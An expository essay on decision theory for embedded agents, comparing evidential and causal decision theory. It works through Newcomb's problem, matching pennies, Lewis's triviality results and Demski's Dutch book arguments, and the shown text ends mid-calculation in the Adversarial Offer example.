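# Do consistency requirements on counterfactuals settle what an embedded agent should do?

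## What is an agent asking when it asks what its own action would cause?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The standard method is to calculate an expected utility for each available action and take the action with the highest. To calculate it, the agent lists the outcomes that might follow if it took the action, scores how good each one is, and averages the scores, giving more weight to the more probable outcomes. The difficulty is that the agent will take only one action, so every other average depends on supposing that it does something it never does. Such a supposition is called a counterfactual, and philosophers have disagreed for more than half a century about how an agent should evaluate counterfactuals about itself.

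Much of the theory of rational action avoids most of the difficulty by placing the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, a man playing a video game. The game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. Alexei can run through the possible presses and compare the results, and nothing in the game fixes which button he will press. The best-known mathematical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, an idealised learner that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, tests possible actions on each program, and picks the actions with the highest weighted average reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it assumes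 that no event in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing.

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant's example is Emmy, who is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings. A model good enough to predict those surroundings may predict Emmy too, and the action she takes is then "just another fact about the environment". A program that can read its own source code is in the same position. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), single-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, typically assumes a clean split between agent and environment. The paper shows how this split fails for AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour falls outside that class, so its hypotheses don't include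 a world that contains a second AIXI.

### Two expectations for one action

Let P be the agent's world model, a probability distribution over everything that might happen, including what the agent does. Let A be the action the agent takes and U the utility it gets. Each possible action a then has two expectations.

The *conditional expectation*, e(a) = E(U | A = a), is the expected utility under the world model, given that the agent takes a. The *counterfactual expectation*, c(a), is the utility that the agent estimates would result if it took a, by whatever method it uses to evaluate its options. The second definition is deliberately loose. One agent might compute c(a) from a causal diagram, while another might set it equal to e(a).

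The distinction hardly matters for Alexei, because his actions enter the game as inputs and give no evidence about it. It matters once the world model includes the agent. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, the world is generous and the agent presses the left button 90% of the time. In the second, the world is stingy and the agent presses left 10% of the time. The button itself does nothing. If the agent feeds "left" into each hypothesis as an input, the odds stay even. If it conditions on "left", the probability of the generous hypothesis rises to 90%, because that hypothesis better predicted the press. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that has a single distribution over the whole history of actions and observations and evaluates an action by conditioning on it. Hypotheses that predicted the action well therefore gain weight.

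Choosing the action with the highest e(a) is *evidential decision theory* (EDT), and Wyeth and Hutter classify their modified AIXI as a sequential form of it. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) holds fixed everything that the action does not physically cause and chooses the action with the highest resulting expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the idea to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978. Philosophers mostly use the name CDT in this sense, but Abram Demski's essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* applies it to any theory that chooses by counterfactuals, whether or not they track physical causes.

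EDT can look circular. The agent chooses the value of A by comparing values of E(U | A = a), yet the condition "A = a" seems to presuppose that A already has a value. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, answers that the agent has its model first, the model produces the act, and only then does reality turn out to match the model or not. This is a good answer when the agent's model leaves the act open, but it helps less when the model already specifies the act.

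### When the agent already knows what it will do

Probability textbooks define a conditional probability as a ratio:

P(B | A = a) = P(B and A = a) / P(A = a)

The ratio needs a denominator above zero. Suppose an agent with two options deduces from its own source code that it will take the first. The second option now has probability zero. So does the second option together with any outcome whatever, and the ratio comes to 0/0. The conditional expectation of the second option is neither high nor low; it does not exist. EDT instructs the agent to compare two numbers, and the agent has one. (The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that reasons logically about itself passes up a $10 bill for a $5 one, is a relative of this failure.)

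Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the general point in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic agent in a deterministic world takes exactly one action, so a sufficiently accurate world model gives every other action probability zero. Better self-knowledge therefore leaves the agent with fewer options it can evaluate.

An obvious repair is to give every action a probability above zero. Wyeth and Hutter's variant of AIXI does this automatically, because its starting distribution gives every finite history some positive probability. But an action's expected value can be defined and still be the wrong basis for a choice. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had hit its circuits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worse action pays $5, the better one pays $10, and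 an agent with damaged circuits can expect to lose $20 later. Conditional on taking the better action, the agent expects a net loss of $10, so it takes the $5. The agent has correctly worked out how things go for agents of its kind that take the better action, but it needed to know how things would go if it took that action with its circuits intact.

One could also take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by the ratio, so that they can have values even where the denominator is zero. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that philosophers have discussed this approach, generally keeping the ratio wherever it applies. The approach restores a number for every action, but the agent's unconditional probabilities no longer determine all of these numbers, so something else must determine the rest.

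Isaac Levi objected at an earlier step. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent has no degrees of belief about what it will do while it is deciding, and P(A = a) has no place in the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may legitimately assign such probabilities, and that CDT can do without them in any case. Levi's position has some appeal for a person in the middle of a decision, but it is harder to maintain for an embedded agent, whose world model includes the machine it runs on. A designer would have to make an exception in the model to keep the machine's output from having a probability.

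### Newcomb's problem

The two expectations can differ even when every action has a probability well above zero. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. Neal (2026) gives a careful modern statement of it in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A Predictor examines a participant and forecasts whether she will take only an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. If it forecasts that she will take only the opaque box, it puts $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise, it leaves the opaque box empty. She starts deliberating only after the contents are fixed, and she can take as long as she likes. She knows all this, and she knows that the Predictor is right with the same probability whichever choice a participant makes. Let that probability be 99%, and let utility be money.

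| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The conditional expectations follow directly:

e(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

e(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT takes one box, by a margin of $979,000. At these stakes, it would do so with any Predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate. Neal builds on this to argue that a Predictor modestly better than a coin toss needs only the statistical patterns that people's choices probably exhibit. This is a reply to critics who have dismissed the problem as science fiction.

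For the causal calculation, Sjölander represents the situation as a set of equations, one for each variable, in which the right-hand side causes the left. Supposing an action means deleting the equation that would have produced it and setting the action by hand. Everything that does not lie downstream of the action stays as it was, and the forecast does not lie downstream. Let q be the probability that the participant gives to the opaque box being full. Then:

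c(one box) = q × $1,000,000

c(both boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is, so CDT recommends taking both. The value of q depends on the probability p that the participant assigns to taking one box: q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p).

| p, her probability of taking one box | c(one box) | c(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $19,800 | $20,800 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
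| 99% | $980,200 | $981,200 |

The conditional expectations are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both in every row. At even odds, the two methods differ by $490,000 on the value of each action. As she becomes certain that she will take both boxes, c(both boxes) falls to $11,000, which equals e(both boxes), and the methods then disagree only about the value of taking one box, the action she won't take.

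All of this assumes that the 99% figure holds given everything else the participant knows. Suppose she could notice in herself the inclination that the Predictor had detected, and so learn what it had probably forecast before she chose. Her choice would then give her no further evidence about the box's contents, the conditional expectations would favour taking both boxes, and EDT and CDT would agree. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that this kind of reflection leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes. Neal rules it out by stipulating that nothing the participant knows may change her estimate of the Predictor's accuracy, given her choice. That stipulation is easier to accept for people, who know themselves poorly, than for a program with a full description of itself.

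Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus, and he favours taking both boxes wherever the Predictor relies on ordinary statistical evidence. One side points out that people who take one box leave richer. The other replies that the money is already in the box or not, and that leaving $1,000 behind cannot change that. The same conflict arises for identical copies of a program, because their choices match although neither causes the other.

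### Counterfactuals for talking and counterfactuals for choosing

A good account of the English word "would" may not settle what an agent is asking, because choosing an action requires something different from most ordinary counterfactuals. Those are mostly about the past. A listener can usually make sense of "If it had rained, we would have stayed at home" by taking what the travellers believed that morning and adding rain. Stalnaker's 1968 theory counts such a sentence as true when its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half holds. Philosophers test theories like this against the judgements of competent speakers. A counterfactual used for choosing has to give a value for every option before the agent acts, including options the agent is sure it will reject, and it is tested by how well an agent fares when relying on it.

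Everyday speech also allows reasoning backwards from an act to its causes, which philosophers call backtracking. A friend may say of a cautious woman on a clifftop that if she were to jump, she would have a parachute on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises a deliberating agent against backtracking, and this is sound advice for the woman, who should not assume she has a parachute when deciding whether to jump. But in Newcomb's problem the same advice rules out "if I took one box, the Predictor would have foreseen it", which is most of the case for taking one box. Anyone who bans backtracking from deliberation has already sided with CDT, so they need a separate argument for the ban.

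Demski looks for such an argument in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, where he claims that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, however it arrives at them. If a participant gives both options nonzero probability, this requirement makes c(one box) $990,000 and c(both boxes) $11,000, so she takes one box. If an agent gives an action probability zero, the ratio formula leaves the conditional expectation undefined, so the counterfactual expectation has nothing to equal. Does requiring an agent's counterfactual expectations to agree with its world model then determine its choice?

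## What exactly do the different consistency requirements demand?

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests treating counterfactuals as mathematicians came to treat probabilities. The axioms of probability allow two people looking at the same clouds to give rain a 20% chance and a 70% chance, but they forbid one person from giving 70% to both rain and no rain, because P(not A) must equal 1 − P(A). Demski thinks that someone trying to invent these axioms would have gone wrong by looking for the objectively correct belief in every situation, and that looking for one correct procedure for evaluating untaken actions is the same mistake. On this view, an agent's counterfactual expectations may be subjective but must still be coherent, and the axioms that define this coherence have yet to be found.

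There are three candidates, with the weakest at the top:

| Requirement | Formula | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Truth preservation | If P(A = a) = 1, then P(X \| do(a)) = P(X) for every X, so c(a) = E(U) | An agent that is certain to do a, but expects something different on the supposition that it does a |
| No systematic correction | Over repeated decisions, actual utility minus c(a), for the action taken, averages out to zero | Errors that an efficient rule could detect and keep correcting |
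| Agreement | c(a) = e(a) whenever P(A = a) > 0 | Any gap between the two expectations, even in a single decision |

Here P(X | do(a)) is the probability that the agent gives to X on the counterfactual supposition that it does a.

### Truth preservation

Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, begins with the idea that supposing something true should lead to the truth. Supposing that 2 + 2 = 3 might produce a strange alternative mathematics, but supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should produce the ordinary kind. Likewise, if an agent does take an action, its counterfactual about that action should match what happens. Writing C(X | a) for "if the agent did a, X would happen", *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* states this as an axiom:

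C(X | a) and a together imply X.

This inference, modus ponens, lets an agent test its counterfactuals about actions. For example, if the agent believes that pressing a button would ring a bell, it can press the button. If the bell doesn't ring, the belief was false.

The axiom is slightly weaker than the formula in the table. For an agent that is certain to do a, modus ponens guarantees only that C(X | a) is no more probable than X. The two are equally probable if we add the converse principle, that whenever a and X are both true, X would have happened if the agent had done a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* calls this And-to-If and gives an example in its favour. A friend says that you would win if you bet on heads. You bet, the coin lands heads, and your friend says "See, I was right!" But And-to-If also permits the inference from "a fair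 coin was flipped and landed heads" to "if the coin had been flipped, it would have landed heads", which sounds wrong. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker both kept the principle and explained the oddity as a feature of conversation, while others have dropped it.

Modus ponens has wide support for simple counterfactuals, though some philosophers reject it for counterfactuals nested inside others. Some theories give it up more generally. In the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's semantics, a counterfactual can be true because its second half is sufficiently probable given its first, and the principles that tie counterfactuals to the actual world are no longer logical truths. Under such a rule, "if she bought a lottery ticket, she would lose" could be true of a woman who bought one and won.

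These disputes matter more for the meaning of English sentences than for choosing. Before she buys the ticket, the woman needs an average utility over winning and losing. If she is certain to buy it and that average equals the utility she expects to get, she meets the numerical requirement, whatever she thinks of the sentence about losing.

How far does truth preservation restrict an agent that is unsure what it will do? Suppose that every possible world contains a fact about the utility that action a would bring there, and call this utility U_a. In worlds where the agent does a, truth preservation makes U_a equal to the utility it actually gets. In the other worlds, truth preservation is silent. With p for the probability that the agent does a:

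c(a) = p × e(a) + (1 − p) × E(U_a | the agent does something else)

The participant in Newcomb's problem is equally likely to take one box or both. In the worlds where she takes both, the opaque box is full only 1% of the time, so under causal reasoning one-boxing would yield an average of $10,000 there. Since e(one box) is $990,000, the formula gives 0.5 × $990,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $500,000, which matches the causal figure given earlier. CDT therefore fully satisfies truth preservation but still disagrees with EDT.

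### Permissive CDT

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes Permissive CDT, which accepts only modus ponens and perhaps a few other axioms, all weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation. Permissive CDT doesn't require it to try actions that look bad, because an agent that had to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. The agent still experiments when it expects the value of the information to outweigh what it loses by experimenting.

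Suppose a Permissive CDT agent takes one box and finds $1,000,000. It must now accept that taking one box would yield $1,000,000, since it did. It may still believe that taking both boxes would have yielded $1,001,000, or it may believe that the Predictor would have foreseen this and left the agent with $1,000. No observation of that round can refute either belief. Both are coherent under Permissive CDT, just as 20% and 70% are both coherent probabilities for rain.

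Demski rejects Permissive CDT but considers it plausible enough to state carefully. It suits anyone who thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem comes down to differing opinions about what would have happened. Its weakness appears when an agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision.

### No systematic correction

Truth preservation is easiest to apply to an agent that fully understands its situation, but most agents have to learn about theirs. Demski points out that a Bayesian agent, which starts from a prior distribution and updates it on evidence, isn't guaranteed to learn the right counterfactuals in its actual situation. This is so even if it meets one possible standard for doing its best, which is to respond well on average across the situations possible under its prior. He therefore proposes that an agent should not be able to systematically correct its own counterfactuals.

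The model for this proposal is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It uses a market in which computer programs trade shares in statements. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the market kept pricing statements of some easily recognised type at 50 cents although all of them turned out true, a simple program could make unlimited profits by buying every one, so the market would fail the criterion. A market that meets the criterion can still misprice many statements early on, but it can't repeat an error forever if a trader could efficiently spot the pattern.

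Demski states his version for counterfactuals only informally. One way to make it exact is to let a_n be the action the agent takes in round n, c_n(a_n) the agent's counterfactual expectation for that action, and u_n the utility it gets. If an efficient rule picks out infinitely many rounds, using the history and the action taken but not the result, the average of u_n − c_n(a_n) over those rounds should approach zero. The rule might pick every tenth round, or every round in which the agent took one box. Actions the agent never takes don't enter the average, so this requirement doesn't force the agent to try anything it considers dangerous.

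### Matching pennies against an opponent who sees the move

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Demski considers an unfair version in which the opponent sees the agent's move before replying, so the agent always gets 0. But if the agent's counterfactuals hold the opponent's reply fixed, then whichever move it makes, it believes the other move would have gotten it 1.

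Let h be the probability that the agent gives to playing heads. Before it moves, its expectations are:

c(heads) = h × 0 + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h

c(tails) = h × 1 + (1 − h) × 0 = h

So it prefers whichever move it considers less likely. If it could predict that it was about to play heads, tails would look better, so it would play tails and the prediction would fail. The agent's choices therefore look random even to itself, with h close to 1/2. It expects 1/2 from either move but gets 0 every time.

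Now give it a third option, to abstain for a certain payoff of 1/4. The agent compares 1/4 with 1/2 and keeps playing. An EDT agent that understands the game has a conditional expectation of 0 for heads and 0 for tails, so it abstains and collects 1/4 in every round. (The 2018 essay has "the EDT agent" pursuing the illusory 1/2. This must be a slip for the CDT agent, because a few sentences earlier the essay gives the EDT agent an expectation of 0.)

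Truth preservation does not rule out the losing agent's counterfactuals. After it has played heads, supposing heads gives 0, which is what it got. If it were ever certain to play heads, h would be 1 and c(heads) would be 0, which is also right. Permissive CDT therefore allows an agent to forgo 1/4 per round forever. The ban on systematic correction does rule out these counterfactuals, since the agent's expectations are wrong by 1/2 in every round and the rule "subtract 1/2" would correct them. The agreement requirement rules them out in the first round, because 1/2 is not 0.

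An agent cannot get this protection just by adding counterfactual statements to a logical inductor. Suppose traders can buy or sell shares in the payoff of heads and in the payoff of tails, both priced at 1/2, and one trader sells a share of each. The agent plays heads. The heads share is now worth 0, so the trader gains 1/2 on it. But the agent still believes that tails would have paid 1, so the tails share rises to 1 and the trader loses 1/2, earning nothing overall for being right about heads. If the market instead cancels bets on the untaken move and refunds the stakes, the trader keeps its 1/2 in every round. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* draws the same contrast between bets on counterfactual statements, which stay in force, and conditional bets, which lapse when their condition is false.

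Blaming the game instead of the agent is reasonable when heads and tails are the only options, but not once the agent can abstain, because some agents then get 1/4 and this agent doesn't. Demski reports that a colleague proved a theorem about when an agent has no reason to envy another agent's actions, and that the theorem excludes games like this one. The colleague calls them unfair because their payoffs depend on the agent's choice in a way that makes success impossible.

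Defenders of CDT have a better answer. In the game as described, the agent's move physically causes the opponent's reply, so ordinary causal reasoning would not hold the reply fixed and would give 0 for both moves, as EDT does. The losing agent follows CDT only in the broad sense that it uses counterfactuals of some kind to choose. To trap a causal reasoner, the opponent has to predict the move and commit to a reply beforehand. If the predictor is perfect, causal reasoning gives the expectations 1 − h and h calculated above, and the agent makes the same mistake.

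### Agreement

The ban on systematic correction applies to long runs of similar decisions, so a single choice can't violate it. It also allows errors about actions that the agent takes only finitely many times. Suppose someone faces Newcomb's problem every day and always gives taking one box a 1% probability. If her probabilities are well calibrated, she will take one box about once every hundred days, and her low causal expectation for it will prove wrong each time. But if that probability shrinks quickly enough, she will take one box only a few times in her life, and the error won't show up in any long-run average. The agreement requirement still applies to her every day, as long as the probability stays above zero.

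The earlier formula shows how much more agreement demands than truth preservation. Subtracting e(a) from both sides gives:

c(a) − e(a) = (1 − p) × [E(U_a | the agent does something else) − e(a)]

If the agent is unsure what it will do, the gap disappears only if the bracket is zero. In other words, what the action would bring must be the same, on average, in the worlds where the agent takes it and in the worlds where it doesn't. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, derives the corresponding result for the probability of a counterfactual sentence. He combines modus ponens with the assumption that the counterfactual is probabilistically independent of its own "if" clause, and concludes that its probability equals the conditional probability. (And-to-If is needed as well, since modus ponens alone gives only an inequality.)

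Bradley makes the independence assumption for an imaginary Expert who reasons perfectly and knows everything that anyone could know at the time. His example is Jim, a canny investor who is wondering whether to buy ostrich-farming futures. If Jim bought them, an ordinary observer would have evidence that they are a good investment, but the Expert would learn nothing from it because he already knows the state of the market. So the observer, unlike the Expert, can believe both that if Jim does invest he will make money, and that if he were to invest he would lose it.

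A participant in Newcomb's problem is in the position of the ordinary observer, because her choice is evidence about the opaque box. Her two expectations agree only if she thinks that taking one box would have brought an average of $990,000 even in the worlds where she takes both, although the opaque box is empty in 99% of those worlds. This is implausible on the causal view, where the boxes are already filled and their contents would have been the same whatever she chose. It is more natural if the Predictor's forecast would have been different had she chosen differently. Truth preservation is compatible with both views, but the agreement requirement rules out the causal one.

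Agreement is the strongest of the three requirements only for an agent whose world model is free of systematic errors. It implies truth preservation, because conditioning on something certain changes nothing, but it does not by itself prevent systematic errors. In matching pennies, an agent with a poor world model might expect to get 1/2 given that it plays heads. If its counterfactual expectation were also 1/2, the two would agree and both would be wrong in every round.

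### Can agreement be the probability of a proposition?

Perhaps the most natural way to state the agreement requirement is that the probability of "if a, then X" should equal the probability of X given a. Stalnaker proposed this in 1970 for indicative conditionals, which concern what is actually the case ("if she takes one box, it is full"). Writing a > X for the conditional, *Stalnaker's thesis* is:

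P(a > X) = P(X | a), whenever P(a) > 0

In 1976, Lewis showed that the thesis leads to absurd results if it holds for every rational probability function. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* identifies two main assumptions in his proof, the thesis itself and the rule that an agent who learns something should adopt its old probabilities conditional on what it learned. *Probability and triviality* gives a short version of the argument. Let P_X be the agent's probabilities after learning X, and suppose that a is compatible with both X and not-X.

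1. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(a > X) = P(a > X | X) × P(X) + P(a > X | not X) × P(not X).
2. P(a > X | X) is the probability of the conditional after learning X. By the thesis, this equals P_X(X | a), which is 1.
3. P(a > X | not X) is the probability of the conditional after learning that X is false. By the same reasoning, it is 0.
4. So P(a > X) = 1 × P(X) + 0 × P(not X) = P(X).

The thesis therefore makes the probability of every such conditional equal to the probability of its second half. If a participant is equally likely to take one box or both, the opaque box has a 50% probability of being full, but a 99% probability given that she takes one box. The thesis would require these two probabilities to be equal.

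Philosophers have looked for ways to avoid Lewis's results. *Contextualist Theories of the Indicative Conditional and Stalnaker's Thesis* (2014) notes that the results depend on "if" not being context-sensitive. If learning X changes which proposition the words "if a, then X" express, step 2 fails. *Triviality Pursuit* adds a further result against the thesis, and says that the thesis has supposedly been refuted many times and revived a number of times.

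The four steps also apply when the conditional is counterfactual, because none of them depends on the grammatical mood of the "if". One could replace a > X with Demski's C(X | a) throughout. So adding the axiom P(C(X | a)) = P(X | a) to Permissive CDT isn't enough to make it satisfy the agreement requirement, at least if the axiom must still hold whatever the agent learns.

Brian Skyrms had a different proposal for counterfactuals. According to *Skyrms's thesis*, the probability of a counterfactual is the agent's expectation of an objective chance:

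P(a > X) = the sum, over every hypothesis π about the chances, of P(π is correct) × π(X | a)

In *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, Fusco compares the two theses with an example. Two coins from the same factory have the same chance of landing heads, which is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. How probable is it that the second coin lands heads if the first does? On Stalnaker's thesis, the answer is the conditional probability. Heads on the first coin is evidence that both favour heads, so this is (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.5 = 82%. On Skyrms's thesis, the answer is the expected chance. The first flip has no influence on the second, so the chance of heads on the second coin is 90% or 10% however the first lands, and its expected value is 50%.

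The same difference separates EDT from CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are already settled when the participant chooses, so the chance that the box is full is either 0 or 1 whatever she does. Her expectation of that chance is her probability q that the box is full, so Skyrms's thesis yields the causal calculation.

Skyrms's thesis escapes Lewis's argument at step 2, because learning that a coin landed heads doesn't show that heads had a chance of 1 beforehand. But the thesis conflicts with And-to-If, as Bradley shows with a bet on a fair coin. You bet on heads and win, and somebody who thinks you didn't bet remarks that if you had, you would have won. You would surely agree, yet the prior chance of winning was 1/2, so the remark is only 50% probable on Skyrms's thesis. If And-to-If and Skyrms's thesis both held for people who have seen the result, everything that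 happens would have had a chance of 1 given what led to it. This is a triviality result for counterfactuals, and anyone who accepts chancy events has to give up one of the two principles. Lewis's results had persuaded Skyrms that conditionals have no truth values, so he presented his formula as a measure of how assertable counterfactuals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes work on applying the lessons about indicative conditionals to counterfactuals as having barely begun.

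The agreement requirement in the table, c(a) = e(a), avoids Lewis's argument because it equates two numbers and doesn't involve the probability of a conditional. The participant described earlier is equally likely to take one box or both. Her probability that the opaque box is full, given that she takes one box, would become 100% if she learned that it was full and 0% if she learned that it was empty. She thinks these discoveries equally likely, so if this conditional probability were the probability of a proposition, it would now have to be the average, 50%. But the correct weights for a conditional probability are the probabilities of the two discoveries given that she takes one box. These are 99% and 1%, so the result is 99%. She can calculate c(a) from her current world model in the same way, and recalculate it whenever the model changes.

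But the formula for c(a) in terms of p assumed that every possible world contains a fact about what each action would bring there. If c(a) is always the expectation of such a fact, then requiring the two expectations to agree after every possible update brings back Lewis's result. An agent that keeps them equal whatever it learns must therefore stop treating its counterfactual expectations as estimates of settled facts about untaken actions. Defenders of CDT can fairly ask why it should, and Demski's main answer is that an agent whose two expectations differ will accept bets that together lose it money.

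## Can an agent be made to lose money if the two expectations differ?

A Dutch book argument is an attempt to show that an agent is irrational by finding bets that it would accept one at a time but that together guarantee it a loss. The classic use concerns probabilities. Someone who gives 70% to rain and 70% to no rain should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She pays $1.40 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if someone's betting odds break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a net loss to one side.

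The method could help resolve a stalemate in decision theory. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, worries that trading judgements about cases will end in "an unproductive clash of intuitions". A guaranteed loss is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. Demski made a guaranteed-loss argument against agents that violate the agreement requirement, meaning those with c(a) ≠ e(a) for some action they might take. He published one version in 2019 and a more rigorous one, which is also easier to follow, in October 2020.

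### The bookie's two offers

Suppose that an agent gives action a a probability of 0.1, and that c(a) = 10 and e(a) = 4, all measured in utility. Just before the agent decides, a bookie offers to sell it a bet, B. If the agent doesn't take a, B lapses. If it does take a, the bookie owes it 10 − U, where U is the utility that the action actually brings. (If U turns out to be above 10, the agent owes the bookie. If e(a) were higher than c(a), the bookie would offer the reverse bet, U − c(a).)

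The agent has not begun to choose, so it prices B as it would price a bet on any other uncertain event. Given that it takes a, it expects U to be 4 and B to pay 6. So B is worth:

P(a) × |c(a) − e(a)| = 0.1 × 6 = 0.6

The bookie charges 2d, with d = 0.2. The agent pays 0.4 for something it values at 0.6.

While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers to buy B back for d, or 0.2. Each of the original actions now comes in two forms, one in which the agent keeps B and one in which it sells. The agent compares all of these options by counterfactual expectation:

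| Action the agent is considering | Value of keeping B | Value of selling B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 − c(a) = 0 | 0.2 |
| Any other action | 0, because B lapses | 0.2 |

Selling looks better in both rows, so the agent sells whichever action it takes. It has then paid 0.4, received 0.2 and holds no bet, so it has lost 0.2 however the action turns out. An agent with c(a) = e(a) would have valued B at zero from the start and refused it.

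The bookie needs only P(a), c(a) and e(a), all of which the agent knows, and does not have to predict the agent. A bookie with inside information can take money from a perfectly rational agent, so a book that relied on such information would not show that the agent is irrational.

The less probable the action, the less the agent can lose. The agent will never pay more for B than P(a) × |c(a) − e(a)|, so it cannot lose more than that, however the bookie sets the two prices. In the example the limit is 0.6. If P(a) were 0.001 and the gap stayed the same, the limit would be 0.006, and at probability zero the agent would pay nothing for B. In traditional Dutch book arguments, any sure loss, however small, counts as a failure of rationality. Demski notes that a standard modelled on logical induction would be more lenient. An agent with limited computing power would be expected to lose some money,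 and only unlimited losses would count as a failure, so such an agent might keep a wide gap for an improbable action for a long time.

### An agent that sees the buy-back coming

The book as described fails if the agent knows that the bookie will return and knows how it will respond. Buying B then means paying 0.4 now to receive 0.2 in a moment, so the agent declines. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) reject a similar scheme of their own for this reason in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In that scheme, a seller lets a customer reverse a purchase for a small fee, but a customer who expects to reverse the purchase never makes it. They require the agent to know all the rules of the game, which is fair, since anyone can lose money when some of the rules are hidden.

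The bookie can close the hole by offering 0.2 during the decision for a bet exactly like B, whether or not the agent bought B earlier. By the reasoning in the table, the agent will sell one either way, and it can foresee this before the decision. If it refuses B, it will receive 0.2 and owe a bet worth 0.6, for an expected loss of 0.4. If it buys B, the two bets cancel and it loses 0.2 for certain, so it buys B. It would lose nothing by refusing both offers, but it knows it will accept the later one.

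### Death in Damascus

Demski's 2019 version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, already has this feature. It uses a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. Death has predicted where a man will be tomorrow and will wait for him there. The man can stay in Damascus or run to another city. If Death's predictions are perfect, the man dies whatever he does, and his conditional expectation of surviving is zero for both actions.

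A causal reasoner holds the prediction fixed, so he prefers whichever action he thinks he is less likely to take, like the losing player in matching pennies. In Demski's account, he settles at even odds between the two actions, and either one gives him a 50% counterfactual chance of surviving.

The bookie lets him add a side bet to his action, so his options become stay, run, stay and bet, and run and bet. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. He values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and takes it. After he acts, but before he observes anything else, the bookie offers him 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He now treats his own action as evidence of where Death is, sees no chance of surviving, and accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel, so he loses 0.5. The bookie makes the later offer whether or not he took the side bet, so foreseeing it gives him no reason to refuse the side bet.

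The 2020 version repairs two weaknesses in the 2019 version. First, the 2019 side bet is part of the action, so it can change which action looks best. This does no harm in Damascus, where the bet is equally attractive whether the man stays or runs, but it can spoil the argument in other problems. Second, the man acts before he hears the later offer, so a defender of CDT can say that he learned which action he took and sensibly changed his valuation. In the 2020 version, the agent buys B before it chooses, the buy-back adds the same 0.2 to every action, and the agent observes nothing between the two offers. Combining the 2020 order of bets with the unconditional offer from 2019 makes a better argument than either version alone.

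### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue against CDT in its usual, causal sense. They looked for a case in which a causal reasoner voluntarily accepts a losing deal, and their first case needs no sequence of bets. Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify because people who take both boxes, though they tend to leave with less, never hand over money they could have kept. Someone who expects the opaque box to be empty wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play.

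In the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each. The buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral and has no coin or other randomising device whose outcome the seller can't foresee.

If he buys a box, it contains money only when she predicted wrongly, so for either box:

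e(buy) = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Declining is worth $0, so EDT declines. For CDT, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability 1/2 or more. For that box:

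c(buy) ≥ 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

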